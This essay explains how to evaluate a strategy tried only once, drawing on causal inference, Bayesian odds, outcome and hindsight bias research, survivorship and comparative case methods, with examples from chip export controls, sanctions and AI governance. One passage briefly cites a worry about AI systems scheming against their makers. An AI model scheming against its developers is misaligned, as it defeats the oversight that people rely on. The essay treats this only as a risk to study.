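# How to judge whether a strategy worked when it was tried only once

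## What does it mean to say that a strategy worked?

A strategy is a plan for reaching a goal. For example, a government might restrict exports to slow a rival, or a group of engineers might start a company in the hope of making an industry safer. Evaluating a strategy means working out afterwards what difference it made. In a drug trial, researchers do this by comparing people who received the treatment with people who did not. Large political and commercial strategies rarely allow that comparison, because each is tried only once and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians, political scientists and historians have found ways to learn something from such cases, but all of them require first deciding what "it worked" means.

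Since 2018 the United States has tightened its limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Someone who says these export controls worked may mean only that the government carried out its plan by writing the rules and stopping shipments. Or they may mean that the intended result came about, and Chinese AI companies now trail American ones. The strongest version of the claim is that the controls put Chinese companies further behind than they would otherwise be. An analyst could confirm from trade records that shipments stopped, and from test scores that Chinese models lag, and still not know whether the first caused the second.

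Published verdicts conflict on whether the controls worked in this causal sense. Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working* defends them against the charge that they pushed China into building its own chip industry sooner. Daniel Castro, in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, concludes that they increasingly undermine the American lead they were meant to protect. Both verdicts depend on how the two countries' industries would have developed without the controls. The answer also depends on which result is measured. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) judged that the controls had slowed Chinese chipmaking a great deal but had hardly held back the quality of Chinese AI models.

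### The effect as a difference

Statistics supplies the usual definition. Let Y be some measured result, such as the number of months by which a rival trails. Then

effect = Y(with the strategy) − Y(without the strategy).

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a single unit *u*, which might be a pupil, a plot of land or a country. The unit could receive a treatment *t* or a control *c*, and it has a potential response to each, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) and Y<sub>c</sub>(u). The effect of *t* on *u* is the difference, Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u). Holland stressed that the control is itself a cause, so an effect is always relative to some other cause. The claim that a strategy worked is therefore incomplete until the speaker adds on whom, by what measure and compared with what.

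Only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A pupil who spends the fourth grade on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one, so no one can observe both test scores. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The unobserved outcome, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened if the strategy had not gone ahead or if another had taken its place.

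Holland described two general ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time. Someone who turns on a light feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, because rooms do not usually light up by themselves. They would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The other way is to estimate an average effect across many units, by treating some, leaving others alone, and comparing the two groups' mean results. Both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

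Neither method is much use for a strategy tried only once. The light-switch method requires that earlier exposure have no lasting effect, but strategies do have lasting effects. If the United States lifted its chip controls tomorrow, China would still have the factories it built in response, and would still expect the controls to return. The method of averages needs many comparable units, and here there is only one, China. An evaluator therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the strategy from whatever partial evidence exists, and say openly how they did it.

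### Compared with what?

A baseline is the alternative with which one compares a strategy. The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. In an invented example, a country adopts a strategy to keep a rival behind in some technology. The rival trails by 9 months at the start and by 7 months three years later. Suppose one somehow knew that it would have trailed by 4 months if the country had adopted no strategy, and by 12 under the best plan then available.

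| Comparison | Rival's lag in the comparison | Rival's actual lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation at the start | 9 months | 7 months | −2 |
| No strategy | 4 months | 7 months | +3 |
| The best alternative | 12 months | 7 months | −5 |

The −2 compares the present with the past. It is not an effect of the strategy, because the rival would have gained ground anyway, though it is the figure a newspaper would most likely print. The +3 and the −5 are both true effects of the strategy. The +3 is enough to tell whether the effort achieved anything, but deciding what to do next time also requires the −5.

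A baseline of "no strategy" also has to describe what would actually have happened without the strategy, including how others would have interpreted it. *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, by the political scientist David Baldwin, gives the example of the partial grain embargo that the United States imposed in response to the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons of grain in 1980. Some critics said it should have done nothing about grain, which would have meant going ahead with the largest grain deal the two countries had ever made.

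A score of −5 also doesn't prove that the planners chose badly, because the table leaves out costs. The better plan may have been three times as expensive. For such cases, Baldwin borrowed a rule from the economist Herbert Simon, which is to compare the expensive plan with the cheap plan *plus* whatever the money saved would have bought. This is one reason Baldwin treated "did it work?" and "should they have used it?" as separate questions. A strategy with poor prospects can be the right choice when every other option is worse, and one that reaches its goal can cost too much. Judging the choice by the result alone can lead to outcome bias, which has its own research literature.

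### Why effects are easy to misread

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so people compare the outcome with something they can observe, such as the rival's earlier pace or the experience of another country. That comparison is misleading if there is a confounder, which is something that affected the outcome and either influenced the choice of strategy or changed at the same time as the strategy. Suppose a country bans the export of machine tools to its rival in the same year that a banking crisis sharply reduces investment in the rival's economy. The rival's factories fall behind because of the crisis, but observers attribute the decline to the ban.

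Selection is a common source of confounding. People choose a strategy because of their situation, which also affects the result. For example, a firm calls in a rescue specialist when it is already close to bankruptcy. Most such firms fail, so the specialist's record looks worse than that of managers who never faced a crisis.

Selection may make a strategy look better or worse than it is. Governments seem likely to impose economic sanctions mainly where they expect them to succeed, which would make the record look too good. Baldwin replied that a rational government will also use sanctions with a small chance of success if its other options have a smaller one. Some studies also leave out routine trade disputes, where sanctions tend to do best, and that makes the record look too bad. The errors may cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

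Overdetermination is a problem for the definition of an effect itself. It occurs when several causes are present and each is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a spillway and a relief canal can each carry off a flood alone, and the town below stays dry. If either one were removed, the town would still be dry, so subtracting the outcome without it from the outcome with it gives each an effect of zero, even though the town would flood with neither. The remedy is to consider the effect of the two together as well as the effect of each separately.

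The reverse also happens when two measures each depend on the other. Subtracting either one removes the whole result, so each gets credit for all of it, and people tend to notice only the more dramatic one. Historians readily ask whether sanctions can achieve anything without military force behind them. Baldwin instead asked how well Allied force would have done in the Second World War if Germany and Japan could have kept buying American oil.

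Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if the actor had not. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next-best applicant would have saved nine, so she saves one extra life a week by taking it.

The argument is strong when many people compete to do the same thing, but it is easy to overuse. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave the idea less weight than it had before. It pointed out that when a candidate declines a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the post empty. So evaluators have to find out case by case how replaceable an actor is. A substitute may also come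 late. If a rival company would have launched the same product two years later, the first company's effect is two years of that product, plus whatever those two years changed.

### "This kind of strategy works" and "this one worked here"

Evidence about a type of action does not establish what happened in one instance of it. We can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing whether Jill's smoking caused her cancer. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) takes that example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and adds that it combines two distinctions, one between the general and the particular, and the other between looking forward from a cause and looking back from an outcome. Statisticians call the forward-looking problem "effects of causes" and the backward-looking one "causes of effects", a division that *Effects of Causes and Causes of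 Effects* (2021) traces to John Stuart Mill in 1843.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how wide the gap can be. Doctors gave heart-attack survivors either a placebo or one of several drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In the final count for two of the drugs, flecainide and encainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final Report CAST Study*, 1991). That is about 83 deaths per thousand patients, compared with 35. Because patients were assigned to a drug or placebo at random, the trial is excellent evidence that the drugs killed people.

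Death rates alone can't show whether the drug killed a particular patient who took it and died. Perhaps all of the 35 per thousand who would have died on placebo would also have died on the drug. Then the drug caused the other 48 of the 83 deaths per thousand, or 58%. But the drug may instead have saved all 35 and killed 83 people who would otherwise have lived, in which case it caused every death. That seems medically far-fetched, but the death counts fit both possibilities equally well. The probability that the drug killed this patient is therefore between 58% and 100%, and a larger trial with the same death rates would not narrow the range. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explains that, in general, a trial measures how often each potential outcome occurs in a separate group, so it can't show which pairs of outcomes the same person would have had with and without the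 drug.

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, concluded that a question about the cause of a single outcome may have no well-determined answer, only limits within which any answer must lie. For most grand strategies we can't set even those limits, because no one ran a trial. The closest substitute is a success rate over past cases, which is hard to interpret. One much-quoted estimate holds that economic sanctions succeed 35% of the time, which many writers call low. Baldwin (2000), in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, remarked that .350 is a superb batting average in baseball, but that no one knows what a good average is in foreign policy.

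Further facts about the individual case, especially about what happened between the cause and the outcome, can narrow the limits. We may learn more about one death from an autopsy than from a thousand other patients. Political scientists have developed the same idea into a method called process tracing.

### From activity to final outcome

A strategy is meant to reach its goal through a chain of events. The chain begins with an activity, such as officials refusing export licences or campaigners publishing an open letter. Next come intermediate outcomes, which are results on the way to the goal, such as fewer chips imported or a law passed. The last is the final outcome, the result the strategy is for. For the AI strategies discussed here, that is a safe transition to advanced AI. Each link in the chain is a causal claim with its own counterfactual, so a later link can fail even if the earlier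 ones hold.

People who work on AI policy call this middle ground "intermediate goals". Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defined them as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In global health, a cheaper malaria vaccine would be one. The think tank sent the survey to 229 people in late 2022 because the field lacked clarity about which intermediate goals to pursue, and 107 replied.

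So far, people can observe only the intermediate outcomes of AI strategies, because the transition to advanced AI is still under way. Most of these strategies aim to make a catastrophe less likely. Even after the transition ends, observing whether a catastrophe happened will not be enough to determine how likely it was.

So a strategy can fail without the people behind it ever noticing. Brinkman and colleagues (2026) call this "hidden failure" in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*. They treat impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness. People running a safety project can see adoption by counting its users, citations and funding, but they can't see effectiveness, which is the change in risk that follows from the use. If effectiveness is negative, the multiplication implies that every new user increases the risk.

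In the heart trial, doctors enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed. The intermediate outcome was therefore a success across the whole group, but the drug increased deaths. Policies can also backfire. Baldwin noted that an attempt to destabilise a government may rally its people behind it, so he argued that any scale of success needs negative numbers.

The compilation *Quotes* gathers similar worries about AI from interviews given in late 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, said that research meant to keep AI systems from scheming against their makers might become dominant in the field, crowd out an approach that would have succeeded, and then fail. It might also work passably well and lead people to believe the problem is solved. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, discussed the hope that a small number of AI companies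 would be easier to coordinate and regulate. If that hope comes true, very few people will control a very powerful technology, and Toner thinks such arrangements have historically gone badly.

These arguments describe what could happen but don't measure how often it does. Karnofsky put the odds that ambitious work on AI does more good than harm at barely better than even. That is one experienced person's guess, and others would put the odds higher. So even with evidence that a strategy achieved its intermediate outcome, one still has to argue that the outcome did more good than harm.

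### Weighing evidence with odds

Evidence about a single case rarely proves or refutes a causal claim outright. It shifts the balance, and Bayes's rule says by how much. In its most convenient form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than its rival before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

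Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in three chance that an export ban delayed a rival's new factory, which makes the prior odds 1 to 2. Then a memo leaks in which the factory's engineers blame the delay on a machine they could no longer buy. The analyst estimates that such a memo would turn up 60% of the time if the ban caused the delay and 15% of the time if it did not, since engineers sometimes look for excuses. The likelihood ratio is 60/15 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 2, or 2 to 1, so the probability that the ban caused the delay rises to two thirds.

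The minister who imposed the ban would probably declare it a triumph whether or not it worked, with a probability of perhaps 95% if it did and 90% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so such a speech should barely change the analyst's view. Evidence can fit a hypothesis perfectly and still not support it, if it fits the rival hypothesis equally well.

The percentages in such a calculation are judgements, and two careful people may choose different ones, but writing them down at least shows where they disagree. It also guards against counting the same evidence twice. Likelihood ratios multiply when pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis, so a second leaked memo from another factory might double or quadruple the odds again, while ten newspaper articles quoting the first memo would not change them.

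## How much does the outcome tell us about the decision?

The result of a strategy is evidence, and a likelihood ratio can express how strong it is. Its strength depends on what one wants to judge. A decision is good or bad given what the decider knew, or could have found out, at the time, while the result also depends on luck and on what other people do. If 92% of patients survive an operation, a surgeon who recommends it has not reasoned any worse if the patient dies.

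Few people would dispute this in the abstract. In experiments they judge differently.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind the decision in each of 15 short medical cases, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

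This is outcome bias, which means giving an outcome more weight in rating a decision than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. The students already had the odds, so the patient's death gave them no new information about whether the physician had weighed those odds well. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

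Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something they weren't told, so Baron and Hershey also tested simple bets. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. If he gambled, they rated it 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the $200, they rated it 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. So even when people know what the other choice would have led to, they can misuse that knowledge in judging the decision.

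In another experiment, the bias led students to prefer the worse decision-maker. A class of 111 students each imagined having a partner who twice chose which deck to draw a card from. A red card would win the student and the partner $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. Some students read that the partner drew first from the mystery deck and then switched. A black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. A partner who switched after losing had therefore reasoned better than one who switched after winning. Yet of the 29 students whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose partner lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

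In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) publicly registered their hypotheses, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, just as we see only one outcome in life. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. This gap of 1.36 points is larger than the 0.90 that Baron and Hershey found in 1988, perhaps because their students, who read both versions, tried to be consistent.

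The new participants disagreed with the old ones about whether outcomes *should* count. Only 44 of the new participants said outcomes should not count, and even those 44 rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Many people may therefore judge by results on principle rather than by mistake. That principle is often reasonable, but it doesn't apply when the reader already has all the relevant facts.

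### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias can arise even when everyone agrees what the odds were. Hindsight bias leads people who know what happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 2003, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one, which for three of the groups was false. All of them then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. These are the averages for one set of students, with 20 in each group:

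| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six experiments of this kind, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told an outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Another set of students rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

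This might be sensible learning, since news of a Gurkha victory is a reason to think that the Gurkhas were stronger than they seemed. To test this, Fischhoff told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really didn't know, so they had not been able to set it aside. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not, which shows that they didn't see how much knowing it had changed their view.

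Hindsight bias can make a failed strategy look as if it was always likely to fail. The planners then seem foolish to a reviewer for ignoring the signs, even if the signs were faint. Fischhoff also thought that the bias hampers learning, because someone who finds the past unsurprising has little reason to revise the beliefs that failed to predict it.

Attempts to repeat the second of these experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The catalogue lists a second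 failure, from 2024, but that may be an earlier version of the Brazilian study.

Results for real events also depend on what researchers measure. In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (2022), participants showed the bias in their memories and in hypothetical estimates, but still rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable. People's memories of what they used to think are probably somewhat distorted, but the size of the distortion is uncertain, and it doesn't necessarily make an event feel inevitable.

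*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. Reconstructing this is much easier if the planners wrote down their reasons and forecasts before the result came in.

### When the outcome should count

Outcomes can carry real information about a decision, so evaluators who ignore them to avoid both biases would lose that information. Baron and Hershey said that a judge may use the outcome when the decider knew things that the judge does not. In an invented example, a minister orders a naval blockade on the strength of secret intelligence. A historian who has not seen the intelligence thinks it was equally likely to be solid or thin. The blockade had an 80% chance of success if the intelligence was solid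 and a 30% chance if it was thin. When the blockade succeeds, the odds that the intelligence was solid rise from even to 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%, so the historian is right to think better of the minister. If the historian later reads the intelligence in the archives, the success no longer adds anything to the verdict on the minister's judgement.

Outsiders judging governments and companies usually don't see the internal forecasts, and the people who do may have reasons to misdescribe them. So the outcome deserves more weight in these cases than it did in the experiments, where the participants had every relevant fact.

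We can also learn about the world from an outcome, even when it isn't evidence of how well somebody reasoned. A red card from the mystery deck was a reason to expect more red cards from it, while a red card from an ordinary deck, put back and reshuffled, doesn't change what we should expect from the next draw. Such learning may improve our next forecast, and hindsight bias, which distorts our memory of what we thought, may partly be a side effect of it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that in an earlier experiment by Groß and colleagues (2023), the bias appeared together with better estimates for new objects of the same kind.

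### What one success is worth

Suppose that a good strategy succeeds 70% of the time and a poor one 50%, and that an evaluator thinks a government is equally likely to have adopted either. If the strategy succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, so the odds that it is a good one rise from 1:1 to 1.4:1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 58%.

A failure would have changed the probability slightly more. Its likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which lowers the probability to 37.5%. After one success and one failure, the probability would be about 46%, a little below the starting 50%.

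To be more than 95% sure that the strategy is good, the evaluator needs odds better than 19 to 1. Eight successes in a row give 1.4<sup>8</sup> ≈ 14.8, and nine give 1.4<sup>9</sup> ≈ 20.7. So the evaluator needs nine successes in a row, which even a good strategy produces only about 4% of the time. At a good strategy's typical rate of seven successes in ten, the evaluator would need about 36 attempts. The attempts would also have to be independent, but many of the same chance events would affect nine rounds of sanctions by the same government against the same rival.

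These figures depend on how far apart the two success rates are. If a good strategy worked 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, a single success would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the probability that the strategy was good from 50% to 90%. That is why one demonstration can settle whether a new machine flies. But when the poor strategy works half the time, the ratio for one success cannot exceed 2, even if the good strategy never fails.

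One failure can be arbitrarily strong evidence of a bad decision, even when one success would have been only weak evidence of a good one. Suppose a competent space agency loses a crew on 1% of launches and a careless one on 10%. One lost crew then favours carelessness by 10 to 1, whereas one safe launch favours competence by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. It is therefore reasonable to hold an inquiry after a disaster, but the inquiry shows outcome bias if the investigators treat the disaster as proof of carelessness and stop asking what the managers knew.

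### Disasters that have not happened

Many strategies aim to prevent something from happening, and its absence is weak evidence that they work. Suppose a safety programme has either cut the annual risk of a disaster to 1% or left it at 5%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of this is 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904 if the programme worked and 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.599 if it did not. The ratio is about 1.5, so an evaluator who initially thought the programme had a 50% chance of having worked should now put that chance at about 60%.

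At that rate it would take 72 quiet years to pass 95%. A single disaster would favour the 5% hypothesis by 5 to 1, enough to cancel about 39 quiet years. The risk of rarer disasters is even harder to judge. Ten quiet years favour a risk of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by a ratio of only about 1.09, although the first risk is ten times smaller. An unblemished record is therefore weak evidence that such a programme is safe, because luck would probably have produced the same record at the higher risk.

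If the disaster would have left nobody alive to judge the strategy, philosophers disagree about whether survival is even weak evidence that the risk was low. Some say it isn't, because any observer would find that humanity had survived, however high the risk was. Others reply that survival was still less likely if the risk was high. By the same reasoning, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if they had killed him.

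### Extreme success and surviving cases

A spectacular success can be weaker evidence of a good decision than an ordinary one. Suppose half the generals in an army are careful. They win modestly in 80% of their battles and never overwhelmingly. The other half stake everything on surprise attacks, which bring an overwhelming victory 10% of the time and a rout the rest. Every overwhelming victory will then belong to a reckless general, so a staff college that uses the most overwhelming victories as models will encourage its students to be reckless.

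The management scholar Jerker Denrell argues that very high performance in business, even when sustained, can be a sign of risky and inefficient practices. In 2012, he and Chengwei Liu showed that when early success makes later success more likely, the top performers need not have the highest expected skill.

Suppose 1,000 skilled sellers each pitch to ten customers, with an independent 70% chance of selling to each. Another 1,000 less skilled sellers also pitch to ten customers each, but they have a 50% chance with the first, and the other nine copy whatever the first one does. About 28 of the skilled sellers will make all ten sales, and so will about 500 of the less skilled. An employer who hires someone with a perfect record will get a less skilled seller about 95% of the time. Anyone with eight sales out of ten must be skilled, because the less skilled sellers make either ten sales or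 none.

Whether the best record points to the best strategy depends on how much luck could have contributed to it. A perfect score in a chess tournament is good evidence of skill, because players rarely win every game by luck. In a technology market, customers tend to choose whatever is already popular, so a company may dominate because an early lucky break brought it customers, who then attracted more.

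Survivorship can also mislead us. Failed companies close and defeated plans are forgotten, so the cases left to study are mostly successes. Suppose 100 firms adopt a bold strategy and another 100 adopt a cautious one. Ten of the bold firms survive and earn $20 million each, while 70 of the cautious firms survive and earn $5 million each. Every firm that fails loses $5 million. A writer who interviews only survivors will find that the bold firms earned four times as much as the cautious ones. Across all the firms, however, the bold ones lost an average of $2.5 million and the cautious ones gained an average of $2 million.

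The long survival of a strategy, or of the organisation behind it, is also weaker evidence of the strategy's quality than it looks. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in a simple model that the average skill of survivors may rise at first and later fall as elimination continues, even though they assumed that skill was unrelated to risk-taking.

### Near misses and imagined histories

An evaluator can learn little from one success or one quiet decade, but can try to get more out of the history that exists. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) suggested that organisations learning from rare events treat things that almost happened, and things that plausibly could have, as additional experience. An airline that has never had a mid-air collision may have had many near collisions. An army that has fought one war can work through how the war would have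 gone if a particular bridge had held. Imagined histories need their own tests, because it is easy to invent one that makes its author look good.

They also recommended studying a single event in rich detail, from several points of view. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) has adopted this idea for aviation. As flying gets safer, people who learn mainly from accidents have less to learn from. The foundation therefore advises treating each rare event as a detailed story rather than a single data point, and comparing how people with different expertise interpret it.

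The main danger is that people can draw opposite lessons from the same near miss. If two aircraft come within a few hundred feet of each other and one pilot swerves in time, managers can conclude that the system is resilient because the last safeguard worked, or that it is vulnerable because every earlier safeguard failed.

Both readings are partly right, because the risk of a collision is the rate of close encounters multiplied by the chance that the last safeguard fails. The near miss is evidence that close encounters are more common than the managers thought. It is also evidence that the last safeguard works, but often very weak evidence. If pilots swerve in time in either 99% or 90% of encounters, one successful swerve is only 1.1 times as likely at the higher rate, even though the lower rate would mean ten times as many collisions. Unless the managers already knew how often such encounters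 happen, the near miss should usually worry them more than it reassures them.

Counts of near misses can also mislead, because people choose which ones to report. After a well-publicised accident, nervous pilots may file more reports even though flying is no more dangerous. An organisation that punishes people for bad news may receive hardly any reports, even if near misses are common.

March and colleagues noted that an organisation needs a shared account of its past in order to act, but can settle on one that is comfortable and wrong. They did not promise that their methods would produce valid knowledge or even ensure an organisation's survival. When a pilot swerves and avoids a collision, finding out why the pilot swerved would help more than arguing over the word "resilient". The safeguard will probably work again if an alarm sounded and the pilot followed a drill, but it may not if the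 pilot happened to glance out of the window.

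## What can be learned from comparing a few cases?

Several governments have imposed embargoes, so an analyst judging one embargo can compare it with the others and ask why only some worked. Valenzuela observed in *Macro Comparisons Without the Pitfalls* that most advice on making such comparisons still rests on two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill published in 1843.

Take four invented embargoes on machine tools:

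| Embargo | Did allies join? | Did the target have its own toolmakers? | Did the target's industry fall behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | No |

With Mill's method of agreement, the analyst takes cases that ended the same way and looks for what else they share. The target fell behind in embargoes A and B, and the only other thing they have in common is that allies joined. With the method of difference, the analyst looks for two cases that ended differently and differ in only one other respect, such as A and C, or B and D. In each pair, the embargo that allies joined worked and the other failed. Both methods therefore point to allied participation as the cause.

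### Why four cases are rarely enough

*Small N's and big conclusions* (Lieberson, 1991) lists what an analyst must assume to infer causes by comparing a few cases: a cause always produces its effect rather than just making it more likely, there are no measurement errors, there is only one cause, and causes don't interact. Lieberson thought that most social processes don't meet these assumptions.

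Suppose an embargo works 70% of the time when allies join and 30% of the time when they don't. Allies then matter a great deal, but the four cases will match the table only 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, of the time. Otherwise at least one case breaks the pattern, and an analyst who follows Mill strictly will reject the right answer. Luck can also create a pattern. If neither factor mattered and each result were a coin toss, the last column would still match one of the other two columns, or be the exact opposite of one, a quarter of the time.

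Now suppose that an embargo works only if both allies join and the target has no toolmakers of its own, so that only B succeeds. Comparing A with C, where the targets have toolmakers, would suggest that allies don't matter. Comparing B with D, where the targets have none, would suggest that allies decide the outcome. Each conclusion is right for that kind of target but wrong for embargoes in general.

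The real cause may also be missing from the table. If banking crises hit the targets of A and B, the crises are a confounder, and a historian using the table will wrongly credit the allies. Listing more factors doesn't solve this problem. An unrelated factor that is equally likely to be present or absent has a one in 16 chance of matching the last column, so a historian who lists 48 such factors should expect three to match.

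Defenders of case studies reply that Mill thought his two methods unsuitable for social questions, and that good historians seldom rely on them alone. These historians use a comparison to find a possible cause, then look within each case for evidence that it operated. *Beyond Mill* (Seawright 2018) defines a cause by comparing what happened in a case with what would have happened in that same case without it. On that view, a second case is useful only to the extent that it approximates what would have happened in the first.

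A few cases can also refute a sweeping claim. One successful embargo without allies disproves the claim that embargoes never work without them. But planners usually want to know whether such embargoes seldom work, and one success doesn't rule that out.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

People who want to know why strategies succeed tend to study successes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this can produce a false pattern. Governments kept tight control of labour in the fast-growing economies of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed it just as much.

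Geddes scored labor repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where governments banned or fully controlled unions, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with each country's growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, more repressive countries grew faster, and the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, they accounted for only 7%, and growth was slightly slower where repression was greater.

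Scholars who drew their cases from East Asia were misled because they had, in effect, selected for fast growth. Economies there grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a fuller analysis might reveal a link hidden by other differences between countries.

Geddes also retested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which Skocpol had based mainly on France, Russia and China. The theory holds that military threats from abroad help cause revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires, searching for defeats in war that involved invasion or lost territory. Of the eight defeats she found, only Bolivia's was followed by a revolution within 20 years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without any recent defeat.

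This refutes the claim that a severe threat always leads to revolution in such countries, but such a threat may still have made revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats was followed by a revolution. Over about 170 years, the nine countries also had nearly 70 other 20-year periods, and only two of those (3%) ended in revolution. However, the higher rate after a defeat rests on a single revolution, in Bolivia.

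The date on which a study stops can mislead in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's experience that countries eventually learn to control inflation. Chile's inflation was 33% in 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, when his figures ended. It did not stay low, and Geddes attributed the two good years to one conservative president's policies. Anyone who judges a strategy just after an unusually good or bad year runs the same risk.

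Studying only successes can still be useful, and Geddes recommended it for finding possible causes and working out how events unfold. It can also test whether a condition is necessary for success, because one success without the condition shows that it isn't. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same problem, warns that selection can mislead even researchers who don't aim to generalize beyond their cases, but adds that misunderstandings have confused parts of the debate.

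### Deciding which cases succeeded

Even an analyst who includes every case has to decide which ones to call successes. The often-quoted success rate of about 35% for economic sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who counted 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five, which lowers the rate to about 4%.

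The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises Pape's reasons. In 18 of the cases, direct or indirect force had decided the outcome. In eight, the target never made the concession the sanctions were meant to extract. Another six were trade disputes, which Pape did not count as sanctions, and he rejected three more.

In the largest group, 18 cases, the dispute is about causes. If force and sanctions worked together, the sanctions may have been necessary even though they were not enough on their own. Counting those 18 cases as successes, while accepting all of Pape's other decisions, gives 23 successes, or 20%. The eight cases without a concession are a stronger objection, because the dispute is about whether the result happened at all.

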